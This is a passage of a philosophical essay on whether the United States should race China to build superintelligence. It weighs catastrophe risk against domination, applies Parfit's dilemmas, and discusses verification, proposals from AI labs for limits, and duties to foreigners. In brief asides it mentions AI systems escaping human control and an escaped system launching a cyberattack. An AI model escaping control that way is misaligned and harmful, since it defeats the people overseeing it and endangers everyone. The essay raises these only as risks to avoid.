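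The government has also tried to slow China down. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been able to use chips abroad that they couldn't import.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the same day and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). At a summit in September, they had set up a channel for handling AI incidents, though CBS News said that summit had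 produced no major breakthroughs (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI.

The third premise, that China won't stop, is plausible but untested. EconoTimes's *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it. Xi's call may commit him to nothing. China's commerce ministry had dismissed Amodei's essay in September as proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony", Stan reports, and researchers quoted in the state-run Global Times complained that Amodei was asking for cooperation and containment at once. Even if China were willing to slow down, the two countries would need a way to check on each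 other. CFR's *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* explains that Anthropic thinks a real pause would require leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped.

### When racing would protect Americans

Suppose the premises about China are true, and that it will race whatever the United States does. Racing could still be bad for Americans, because it protects them from one danger by exposing them to another. It serves them only if

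(fall in the chance of rival domination) × w > (rise in the chance of catastrophe).

Here w measures how bad domination would be for Americans compared with an AI catastrophe. It is 0 if domination would do them no harm and 1 if it would be as bad as the catastrophe. The condition leaves out any harm to people in other countries and how China might respond, which is a separate problem.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 12% if the United States holds back, and China gets to advanced AI first in 90% of the cases without a catastrophe. If a Chinese lead always brings domination, the chance of domination is 79%. If the United States races as well, the chance of catastrophe rises to 20%, but China gets there first in only half of the remaining cases, so the chance of domination falls to 40%. If w is 0.3, the 39-point drop in the chance of domination counts for about 12 points (39 × 0.3), which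 is more than the 8-point rise in the chance of catastrophe, so on these figures the United States should race.

The result is easy to reverse. Each row of the table changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| Change to the example | Gain from racing | Loss from racing | Better for Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8 | 8 | Racing |
| Domination is 0.15 times as bad as catastrophe | 5.9 | 8 | Holding back |
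| Only half of Chinese leads bring domination | 5.9 | 8 | Holding back |
| If the US holds back, China wins 70% of the remaining cases | 6.5 | 8 | Holding back |
| If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 25% | 12.5 | 13 | Holding back |
| Domination is half as bad as catastrophe | 19.6 | 8 | Racing |

Smaller changes have the same effect in combination. If w is 0.25 and a restrained United States loses 80% of the remaining cases, the gain from racing falls to 7.6.

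The chance that China wins if the United States holds back is especially important because American policy can change it. If the United States is far enough ahead that it could slow down and still have an even chance of winning, racing lowers the chance of domination by only 4 points. That reduction matters as much as 1.2 points of catastrophe risk, far less than the 8 points that racing adds. Chip controls could help keep such a lead without making American AI less safe. Someone can therefore support the November rule and oppose racing, both out of loyalty to Americans.

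Winning might not keep Americans free either. Amodei has warned that democracies could take the tools they need to counter autocracies and turn them on their own people. In the original example, racing raises the chance of an American win from 9% to 40%. If more than about two in five of those wins led to tyranny at home as bad as Chinese domination, Americans would be better off holding back.

The example, however, assumes a very high chance of catastrophe. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the chance of a mass-casualty AI disaster by 2050 at only 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. Even if racing caused that whole 4-point difference and every such disaster killed everyone, racing would be worthwhile with w at 0.3 if it lowered the chance of domination by more than about 13 points. Many arguments that seem to be about patriotism are about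 how dangerous AI is. Someone who agrees with Trump that the warnings are about things that won't happen, for example, will think racing adds almost no risk, and then almost any fear of China is enough to justify it.

### Is it better to be ruled or dead?

You can choose a value for w by imagining that you live under foreign domination and have one chance to escape, which will either free you or kill you. If the highest risk of death you would accept is 30%, your w is 0.3. In the original example, racing is better for people who would accept a risk above about 20%.

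People argued about a very similar choice during the Cold War, when some opponents of nuclear weapons said it was "better to be red than dead". The philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook debated it in 1958 in the American magazine The New Leader. Russell hated communism, but he thought that if the Soviet Union refused every reasonable agreement on nuclear weapons, the West should give up its own and risk Soviet rule. He reasoned that tyrannies eventually soften or fall, but a nuclear war might kill everyone, and humanity would never recover from that.

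Hook replied that survival isn't the highest value, and that people who will do anything to stay alive will betray anyone. He also denied that the West had to choose between surrender and death. He thought that if the West was plainly willing to fight, the Soviet Union would probably not attack, and people in the West could stay both free and alive.

Hook's point about deterrence doesn't transfer well to racing. If a nuclear threat works, nobody has to carry it out, although weapons can still go off by mistake and a crisis can escalate. But to win a race to superintelligence, a country has to take the dangerous step of building it, even if its rival never intended to attack.

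A different problem with Russell's argument is that an AI tyranny might never fall. Aschenbrenner pointed out that earlier dictators had to fear coups and uprisings, whereas a ruler with an obedient robot army and police force wouldn't. A six-year-old American might then live his whole life under foreign rule, and so might his children and grandchildren. That is a strong reason to give domination more weight than Russell did. But if a catastrophe kills the boy next year, he will lose the rest of his life and never have children. A very bad regime might also change from within, for instance under a kinder ruler, though nobody can count on that.

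"Domination" also covers very different outcomes. During the Cold War, Finland had to avoid offending the Soviet Union in its foreign policy, but it remained a democracy, and few Finns would probably have accepted a one-in-five chance of death to escape that constraint. Most Americans would be in a similar position if China used an AI lead to take Taiwan or dictate terms of trade. Occupation with constant surveillance would be far worse. If a rival meant to kill most of the population, w would be close to 1. The w in the condition has to be an average across these outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is, whereas people who argue for racing tend to describe the worst of them.

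The right value also depends on what a person is loyal to. A mother who cares mainly about her son will probably choose a low value, since he could still fall in love, have friends and raise children under a government she detests. A patriot who loves the American constitution may choose a higher one, since foreign rule would destroy it. But the constitution wouldn't survive if AI killed everyone, so even she has little reason to think foreign rule worse than extinction. She might think foreign rule worse than a catastrophe that killed a tenth of Americans but left the republic intact.

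Hook was entitled to prefer death to Soviet rule for himself. A government that races on behalf of citizens who agree with him imposes the same risk on citizens who don't, and on children too young to have a view. Holding back would also impose risks on many of them. But someone who survives domination can still hope and work for something better, which is a reason to be careful about risking other people's lives to avoid it.

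### Medicine and money

The prospect of new medicines is a reason to go faster, but a much weaker one than an 8-point rise in the risk of catastrophe is to slow down. About three million of 340 million Americans die each year. An 8-point rise in the chance that everyone dies means about 27 million more American deaths in expectation. Even if AI ended death on the day it arrived, racing would have to bring it about nine years sooner to save that many people. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two by slowing down. On the same generous assumption, a two-year delay would lead to six million American deaths, so the delay would be worth it for Americans if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1.8 points.

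Counting years of life instead of lives would make waiting look better still, unless superintelligence also made lives enormously longer, as in Bostrom's models.

Amodei wants to slow AI development, even though he knows the harm delay can do. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago.

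Medicine is also a poor reason for insisting that one's own country be first. A drug discovered in Shanghai works just as well in Ohio. China might refuse to sell it or charge a great deal for it, but Americans would usually benefit much more from having the drug than from having invented it. Being first matters more for profits. The Action Plan argues that whoever has the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and collect broad economic benefits. Those profits may be huge, but, as with Jones's planner, extra income is a poor reason for people who are already comfortable to risk their lives. Ordinary citizens also might not get the money. If AI replaces a clerk in Ohio, a higher share price for a company in California doesn't help her unless she owns shares or the government taxes the gains and gives her some of the money.

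### Do Americans want the race?

If a government is its citizens' trustee, it should care what they want. Americans seem to favor safety over speed by a wide margin. In 2025, Gallup ran a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to win its technology competition with China. In the survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most adults thought AI was developing too fast.

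These results are evidence against the claim that American voters are demanding a race, but they don't show that voters would accept a Chinese lead. A voter may want safety rules while assuming that the United States will stay ahead, or may think AI is moving too fast but want China to slow down first. The discontent may also have little to do with catastrophe. Superville and Tang report that Americans in both parties worry about data centres' effects on farmland, water supplies and electricity bills.

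A better survey would describe both dangers and ask how much risk of one danger respondents would accept to avoid the other. Their answers might well depend on how the survey described Chinese domination, and few people have had reason to think about a choice between a 12% and a 20% chance of catastrophe. Still, a government that plans to raise its citizens' risk of death for the sake of their freedom ought to find out whether they want that trade.

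## When every country's loyalty leaves all of them worse off

The comparison between racing and holding back has so far treated China's behaviour as fixed, but the Chinese government has citizens to protect too. If loyalty to compatriots requires the United States to race, it also requires China to race, and then Americans and Chinese people may both be in more danger than if neither country had raced. Derek Parfit argued, mainly using examples about parents, that duties to particular people can have this result even when everyone carries them out perfectly.

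### Two parents and two children

A moral theory gives people aims, such as keeping their children safe. Parfit (1979), in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, asked whether people could achieve those aims less well because they all followed the theory. He developed the argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

In his simplest cases, two parents who can't communicate each choose between saving their own child from some harm and saving the other's child from a greater harm. Suppose, for example, that Ann's son and Ben's daughter each have an ear infection that will leave them deaf in one ear and an eye infection that will leave them blind. Ann has time to treat either her son's ear or Ben's daughter's eyes. Ben has time to treat either his daughter's ear or Ann's son's eyes.

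| | Ben treats his daughter's ear | Ben treats Ann's son's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Ann treats her son's ear | Both children go blind | Ann's son recovers fully; Ben's daughter goes blind and half deaf |
| Ann treats Ben's daughter's eyes | Ann's son goes blind and half deaf; Ben's daughter recovers fully | Both children go deaf in one ear |

Ann's son will be better off if she treats his ear, whatever Ben does, so a loyal mother will do that. Ben is in the same position. If they both act loyally, both children go blind, but both would keep their sight if each parent treated the other's child.

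Parfit called cases like this each-we dilemmas, because each person's choice serves their own aims better, but everyone's choices together serve those aims worse. These dilemmas can involve many more than two people. In one of his examples, quoted in The New York Review of Books, peasants on overcrowded land can each do better by having more children, but if they all have more, they all do worse.

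Selfish people face the same problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get longer sentences if they both confess than if neither does. Parfit didn't think this refuted self-interest as a theory of rational choice, since each prisoner who confesses has done the best he could for himself. Morality is different because it is supposed to guide everyone. As Adams (1989) explains in a critical review of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argued that self-interest and consequentialism are also self-defeating in some ways, but that only common-sense morality "fails in its own terms".

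Parfit's argument applies beyond families, to a government that puts its own citizens first, because he included patients, fellow citizens and the people we represent among those to whom we have special obligations.

### Parfit's remedy and some objections

Parfit proposed changing common-sense morality only where it defeats itself. In those cases, everyone should ideally do what would best achieve each person's aims, so Ann and Ben should treat each other's children. In practice, a person should do this if they believe enough others will too. If Ben treats his own daughter instead, Ann may treat her own son, who would otherwise go half deaf.

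The revised morality is still partial. Ann cares about the arrangement because it lets her son keep his sight, and she can go on putting him first whenever there is no dilemma. She also needn't help a third child whose parents have nothing to offer in return. The revision brings common-sense morality closer to consequentialism, as Parfit hoped, but not by much.

One objection is that common-sense morality may give Ann a rule to follow, not an aim to achieve. If her duty is only to care for her own son, she fulfils it by doing so, however badly things turn out. This is plausible for some duties. A father who promised to attend his daughter's concert can't fulfil the promise by arranging for two other fathers to attend theirs. The objection is much less plausible when the duty is to protect someone. A mother whose son is drowning wants him rescued and doesn't mind who does it. A government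 that followed every rule of national defence while its citizens died would have failed them.

A different objection is that Ann had to decide what she should do, not what she and Ben should do together. She couldn't influence Ben, and if she had treated his daughter while he still treated his own child, her son would have ended up both blind and half deaf. This seems right about Ann, but it doesn't justify the moral code, because a teacher who taught both parents to follow it would be teaching them to let their children go blind.

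If Ann and Ben can talk to each other, they may not need a new morality. They can promise to treat each other's children, and ordinary morality already requires people to keep promises. Two governments with embassies and telephones are better placed to exchange promises than thousands of peasants are. But a government's promise to foreigners that it will hold back may conflict with its duty to its own citizens, the same duty that made the promise necessary.

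### Two loyal governments

Parfit was not writing about an AI race, and whether his argument applies to one depends on what each country stands to lose and gain. The numbers here are illustrative. Each country loses 100 points in an AI catastrophe and 30 if its rival dominates it, the same 0.3 ratio as in the earlier American example. The chance of catastrophe is 5% if both countries hold back, 12% if one races and 20% if both do. If there is no catastrophe, a country that races alone has a 90% chance of dominating the other, and if both race, each has a 50% chance. If both hold back, neither dominates.

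These are the expected losses to a country's own citizens:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 5 | 36 |
| We race | 12 | 32 |

The 36, for example, is 12 points for the risk of catastrophe plus 24 for the risk of domination (0.88 × 0.9 × 30). The right-hand column shows the choice Americans faced when China was certain to race, where racing is slightly better for them. But if China holds back, racing more than doubles Americans' expected losses.

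Each country therefore wants to do whatever the other does. On these figures, a government should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 35% likely to do the same. Two loyal governments that trust each other can both hold back and lose 5 points each. If they distrust each other, they will both race and lose 32 points each, and neither could reduce its losses by stopping alone. Unlike Ann and Ben, they can avoid this outcome without revising their loyalty, because loyalty already favors holding back when a government expects its rival to hold back too.

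The table leaves out anything a country might gain by winning, such as wealth and influence. If dominating the other country is worth 10 points, the losses become:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 5 | 36 |
| We race | 4 | 28 |

Racing is now better whatever the rival does, even for a government that trusts its rival completely. If both governments race, each country loses 28 points instead of 5, so they are in the same trap as Ann and Ben.

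The change happens when winning is worth about 9 points, and nobody can measure the value of winning that precisely. One way to judge it is to ask what risk of extinction people would accept in order to win. Someone who values winning at 10 points would accept any risk below about 9%. Few citizens would accept even an 8% chance that everyone dies in return for higher incomes or national prestige. Some might for much longer lives, but new medicines would probably reach them even if another country discovered them.

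Both tables also assume the governments agree about the danger. If Chinese officials believe Trump really sees little danger in racing, they have little reason to expect American restraint, even if they are sure he doesn't want to dominate China.

### What the models of a race find

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of several teams competing to develop the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is set at random, and each team chooses a level of care from 0 (reckless) to 1 (completely safe). Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The probability of avoiding disaster equals the winner's level of care.

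A number e, for enmity, measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. When e is 0, a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is much like the weight that the earlier calculation for Americans gave to domination.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and that every capability from 0 to μ is equally likely. With n teams, each team's best choice, given that the others reason the same way, is a level of care of

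s = μ/(n × e),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. If μ is 2 and the teams are completely hostile, two teams will be fully careful and the risk of disaster is zero. With three teams it is 33%, and with five it is 60%. Halving the enmity between five teams cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. Persuading rivals to see each other's victory as less terrible can therefore make everyone safer, even if they go on competing.

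Information makes the race more dangerous in this model. With two completely hostile teams and μ still at 2, the average risk is zero if the teams know nothing about capability, 33% if each knows its own, and 42% if each also knows the other's. A team cuts corners to catch up if it knows it is behind, or to stay ahead if it knows a rival is close. But the teams in the model can't make agreements, and if they could, knowing that a rival was keeping its promise could make the race safer.

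In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. But on those assumptions, a country that is about to lose the race has a strong motive to attack before its rival finishes. Katzke and Futerman add that a race would make loss of control more likely and undermine liberal democracy. They conclude that the United States and its rival face a trust dilemma, like the one in the first table, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and that they can cooperate.

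In the second table, racing alone is better than mutual restraint by only about one point, so the danger of war matters a lot. If racing alone brought even a 2% chance of a war half as bad as an AI catastrophe, restraint would again be better for a government that trusted its rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

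In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using this fear of attack to prevent a race. The great powers would deter one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that came close to giving one state dominance. That could keep both countries in the top left corner of the table even if neither trusted the other. However, each would have to notice a dangerous project in time, and a government whose data centres had just been sabotaged might strike back before it knew whether an invasion was coming.

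In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Such models, like the tables, can't establish how large the prize or the danger is, but they do show that a government which cares only about its own people doesn't necessarily have to race. Whether it should depends on the size of the prize and the danger, and on what it expects its rival to do.

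### What loyalty recommends

In the first table, an agreement that both countries keep is the best outcome either government could get for its citizens. In the second, only racing alone is better, by one point. Compared with a mutual race, the agreement leaves each country's citizens 27 points better off in the first table and 23 in the second. Even an American who feels no obligation to anyone in China should therefore want her government to try hard for an agreement, much as each of Cripps's stranded fathers had to try to organise lessons for his own child's sake.

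Governments can also hold back on condition that the other side does because, unlike Ann and Ben, they can make more than one decision. The United States could delay one large training run by a month and extend the delay only if China delayed one too. If China refused, the United States would have lost a month of its lead and learned something about China's intentions. This fits Parfit's revision, under which people should cooperate only if they expect enough others to join them. Delaying this way also risks much less than holding back alone for the whole race, which is what the 36 in the tables represents.

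Spending on safety doesn't depend on trust. Suppose the United States develops methods that reduce every catastrophe risk in the first table by a fifth, and gives them to China. Even if both countries still race, Americans' expected loss falls from 32 to about 29.

However, safer AI also makes racing more attractive. If every catastrophe risk is a fifth lower, fear of domination counts for more, and a government in the first table should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 49% likely to do the same, up from 35%. Citizens are still better off in every box of the table with safer AI, so this isn't a good reason to leave AI dangerous. But it does mean that safety research can't replace an agreement and might make one harder to reach.

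### Can anyone verify an agreement?

The usual reply is that no agreement would work because neither side could check that the other was keeping it. Inspectors can count missile silos, but an AI model is a file that engineers can copy, and a data centre training a forbidden model looks from the outside much like one answering customers' questions. Aschenbrenner dismissed an early treaty for a similar reason.

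Inspections don't need to be perfect to be useful, though. Suppose that a country which gets caught cheating ends up in a mutual race. The chance of getting caught that would make cheating a bad bet then depends on how much winning is worth:

| Value of winning | Loss from cheating successfully | Loss in a mutual race | Chance of getting caught that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 28 | 4% |
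| 20 | −4 (a gain) | 24 | 32% |
| 30 | −12 (a gain) | 20 | 53% |

If winning is worth 10 points, a country that cheats risks 23 points to gain one, so even poor inspections should deter it. If winning is worth 30, inspectors have to catch cheating more than half the time to deter it. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, which would be hard to hide completely. Inspectors would have more trouble detecting smaller projects or improvements to an existing model.

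A government also has to consider what happens to its own citizens if its rival cheats. With a prize of 10 points and a 50% chance of catching a cheat, it should keep the agreement if it thinks there is more than about a 26% chance that its rival will keep it too. Without inspections, it should race however much it trusts its rival. So verification makes it easier to trust a rival's promise and also gives a government a reason to keep its own.

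These figures are too optimistic if inspectors catch a cheat late. They are based on the honest country racing on equal terms once the cheating is discovered, but by then it may be a year behind. If a few months' lead is enough to disarm a rival, as some advocates of racing believe, an agreement has to limit what each country could do quickly, for example by keeping track of the chips, as well as what it is doing now.

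Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* recommends drawing on decades of arms control, in which rivals had to check on each other with very little trust. It calls for the United Nations to begin work on verification before the next big leap in AI, and for a body broader than any one alliance to have the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems. Setting that up would take years, but independent experts could start working inside AI companies sooner. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, like the supervisors bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. Under an agreement between the United States and China, though, each country's laboratories would have to admit inspectors the other's government trusted. Each side would suspect the other's inspectors of spying, and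 the information they brought home about their rival's progress could speed up the race if the agreement collapsed.

### Limits that AI companies have proposed

American AI companies also face an each-we dilemma. Each may fear that if it slows down alone, a less careful competitor will overtake it. Several have proposed ways to slow down together.

*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki proposed such limits in November 2026, based partly on perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Companies would agree on a series of scores and promise not to go below each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

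OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea a week later. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and that they say OpenAI's own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". But they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to one that didn't. Without those answers, a company that wants to keep the promise can't tell whether the others are keeping it.

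Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but warned that perplexity covers only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, models practise tasks such as coding and solving scientific problems, and two models with the same perplexity can have very different abilities afterwards. Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, so a company could respect the limit and still build something dangerous.

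Both companies' scores are now public, so each knows more about how it compares with the other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that kind of knowledge made the race more dangerous. Publication may not change much, because the companies already learn a lot from each other's released products, but it would be unfortunate if they published the scores and never agreed on the limits.

Even if every American company accepted limits, the United States could still end up holding back alone. Altman and Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, but wants laws that limit how fast AI can improve itself. He also wants the United States to coordinate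 with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

The United States may find it hard to maintain export controls and negotiate a treaty with China at the same time. The controls make it safer for the United States to slow down, and a Chinese government that expects to lose a race has more reason to accept a treaty. But Chinese officials may also see the controls as proof that the United States is trying to win, and so be less likely to believe American promises. The United States could offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, and the offer would be more credible if American officials specified those controls in advance.

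### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). They then announced a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where China's State Council writes "AI". CBS News reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

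Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the United States and China would keep competing but had to work together to reduce risks. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) says the dialogue planned there was to include sharing methods for testing AI. If American and Chinese scientists ran the same tests and got the same alarming results, their governments would find it harder to disagree about the danger, and each would have more reason to believe that the other wanted to avoid it. An incident channel also helps, because a government that quickly learns that a cyberattack came from an escaped AI system is less likely to treat it as an act of war.

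Neither step commits either country to slowing down. BigGo Finance reported that Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen and were both very interested in it, but hadn't gone into how to define it. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained unresolved. Before the two governments could limit superintelligence, they would have to agree on which systems count and what inspectors should measure. Their scientists could start on both questions now without weakening either country's position in the race.

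## Limits on risking foreigners for the sake of compatriots

Even if the talks between Washington and Beijing fail and racing would leave Americans better off than holding back, Americans might have no right to race, because nearly everyone an AI catastrophe would kill is a foreigner. Americans are about 4% of the world's 8.3 billion people. China has roughly 1.4 billion people, as Schmidt and Barrett note, or about 17%. If AI killed everyone, about 96% of the victims would not be American, and 79% would be neither American nor Chinese.

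In the earlier example, racing raised the chance of catastrophe from 12% to 20%, but it made Chinese domination so much less likely that Americans gained overall. Their net gain was worth about as much as preventing 13 million American deaths. But the 8-point rise also means about 525 million more expected deaths among people who live in neither country. Unless those people also gain from a Chinese defeat, the US government could justify racing only by giving one American as much weight as about 40 of them. A mother may well care 40 times as much about her son as about a stranger's son, but it is much harder to believe that an American owes 40 times as much to a stranger in the US as to a stranger abroad.

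### Helping your own and harming others

Most defenders of partiality wouldn't settle the question by weighing lives in this way because, on the common view, partiality gives us stronger duties to help our own people but doesn't weaken our duties not to harm anyone else. For example, a father may buy his daughter an ice cream although the money would feed a hungry child abroad, but he may not endanger other children by speeding through a crowded playground to get it.

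McMahan holds that people have the most room to favor those close to them when giving benefits and the least when causing harm. Most of us think a parent may save their own child instead of two strangers' children. But a parent may not kill an innocent child, even if that child's organs would save two of their own. McMahan expects the limits on favoring compatriots to be stricter, because the tie between them is weaker.

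Pogge (1996), in *The bounds of nationalism*, argues that the priority people may give their compatriots is limited in scope and doesn't justify existing inequalities between countries. Daskal (2013), in *Confining Pogge's Analysis of Global Poverty to Genuinely Negative Duties*, quotes his judgment that a rich person who kills a child in Mali to gain $80 acts worse than one who saves $80 by not sponsoring such a child, who then dies, although the stakes are the same. As Pogge describes ordinary morality, duties not to harm come first, followed by duties to help, which run from next of kin down to unrelated foreigners, so loyalty affects only whom we help first.

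David Miller's agreement counts for more because he defends national partiality. Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, allows governments to favour their own people when providing resources or protecting people from others' wrongdoing. But he requires strict impartiality about duties not to harm, so a government may not violate foreigners' basic rights even to bring its own citizens large benefits. CEME's *And Who is My Neighbour?* likewise holds that we owe compatriots some things we don't owe foreigners, but that our duty to all human beings is mainly not to harm them. Thomas Hurka, in *The justification of national partiality*, asks whether people may care more about their own nation than about others, and someone can answer yes without thinking that they may endanger other nations.

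Some philosophers doubt that harming is worse than failing to help. According to Daskal, Joshua Cohen thinks it disgraceful to refuse help we could easily give to someone in terrible need, whoever caused the need. That view gives foreigners a stronger claim to our help, so it doesn't support putting them at risk. It would support racing only if we added that we may ignore foreigners' needs whenever our compatriots' needs are at stake, and Cohen clearly doesn't think that.

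Samuel Scheffler's account of associative duties, as Lange reports it, is more useful to defenders of racing, since it suggests that you might be allowed to harm someone to get your own child a badly needed benefit. McMahan's organ case is also an imperfect comparison, because the parent in it kills on purpose, whereas a government that races hopes nobody will die.

A closer comparison is a father who drives too fast because his daughter is bleeding to death in the back seat. Most people would forgive him for putting pedestrians at some risk. But they would forgive a taxi driver with a bleeding stranger in the back almost as readily, so the chance to save a life seems to excuse the speeding, and being the girl's father seems to add little. Nobody would forgive a father whose driving was likely to kill 40 people.

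### Why states may ask more of their own citizens

States have to treat foreigners more carefully than citizens in some ways. Goodin collects examples from international law, which he takes as a rough guide to settled moral beliefs. A government can conscript its own citizens, even those who live abroad, but not foreigners. It can dam a river that lies wholly inside its borders and leave its own farmers short of water, but it can't do the same to farmers downstream in another country. It may let a factory's fumes damage its own citizens' health or property, but not the health or property of people across the border.

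One explanation is that a country is a kind of mutual-benefit society. Citizens can fairly bear burdens because they share in the resulting benefits, while foreigners get no share and so owe no sacrifice. Goodin doubts that this fully explains the limit, since foreign workers often contribute a great deal to a country that denies them full benefits. His own view, that each state has the job of looking after its own people, leads to the same limit, just as a doctor assigned to one hospital ward may not take oxygen from patients in another.

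Applied to AI, these rules would let the US government ask Americans, but not Peruvians, to accept some danger for the sake of American freedom, though a 20% risk would be an extraordinary amount to ask. A government that races to build AI imposes the danger on both, which is a bit like drafting Peruvians into the American army.

### Is racing self-defence?

If the United States raced to develop AI, its defenders would say that it was protecting itself against a rival's dangerous programme, and that people may sometimes put bystanders at risk in self-defence. Philosophers of war have thought hard about when this is permissible.

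In this debate, a person is liable to be killed if they have lost the right not to be, usually by taking part in an unjust attack. McMahan, in *Comment on “Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War”*, says that wars almost inevitably kill civilians, few if any of whom are liable. Unless wars are always wrong, something must justify those deaths. Lazar, in *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War*, argues that part of the justification is soldiers' duties to protect the people they love from the severe harms that war threatens. He thinks these duties can override the right to life of some of the people soldiers must kill to win.

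McMahan objected that Lazar hadn't explained how a duty to one's family could override the duty not to intentionally kill someone who isn't liable to be killed. In *A Reply to McMahan*, Lazar says that if killing such people in war is justified, it is justified as a lesser evil. He also denies that his argument permits soldiers to kill noncombatants intentionally.

Anyone who wants to use this argument for racing has to show, among other things, that racing is enough like fighting a war. Some writers object that loyalty to compatriots can't justify killing in war because it doesn't justify killing elsewhere. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* answers that national partiality applies to war but not to everything else. That answer helps a country under attack, but nobody has attacked the United States with AI, and a government that builds a product faster than its competitor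 isn't obviously at war.

Racing is also justified as defence only if it stops the threat. It can't keep a Chinese system from escaping human control, and it adds a second system that might escape. Racing can be justified as a defence against domination, but only if no option safer for bystanders, such as chip controls or a treaty, would protect Americans nearly as well.

Even soldiers in a just war have to limit the harm they foresee but don't intend. *Harming Civilians and the Associative Duties of Soldiers* explains that international humanitarian law requires them to take some steps to spare civilians. Critics object that these steps can require soldiers to risk their own lives, when they also have duties to protect their comrades and compatriots. The closest equivalent in AI would be to spend more time on testing and accept a smaller lead. A government that races is by definition refusing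 to take at least some of those steps.

The harm to bystanders must also be proportionate to the harm averted. No serious theory of war would permit a campaign that would probably spare a country from foreign rule but was expected to kill 525 million people in neutral countries. But if racing added only one chance in 100,000 of killing everyone, the expected deaths outside the two countries would be about 66,000, and a government that faced a real prospect of conquest might be justified in racing.

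Lazar's argument is also awkward for those racing to build AI, because if love for one's family can justify endangering others, then parents in Lima have the same justification for resisting anyone who endangers their children.

### Would foreigners be safer if America won?

Defenders of racing can also say that foreigners should want the United States to win, because it would treat them better than China would. If this is true, Americans aren't sacrificing foreigners.

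Whether racing makes people in other countries better off depends on how badly each winner would behave. In the example, racing lowers the chance that China reaches advanced AI first from 79% to 40% and raises the chance that the United States does from 9% to 40%. The table shows how bad a Chinese victory would have to be for people in other countries before they benefited from racing, as a percentage of how bad a catastrophe would be for them.

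| An American victory, for people in other countries | How bad a Chinese victory must be before racing helps them |
|---|---|
| Harmless | 20% |
| A quarter as bad as a Chinese one | 25% |
| Half as bad | 34% |
| Three quarters as bad | 51% |
| Equally bad | 100% |

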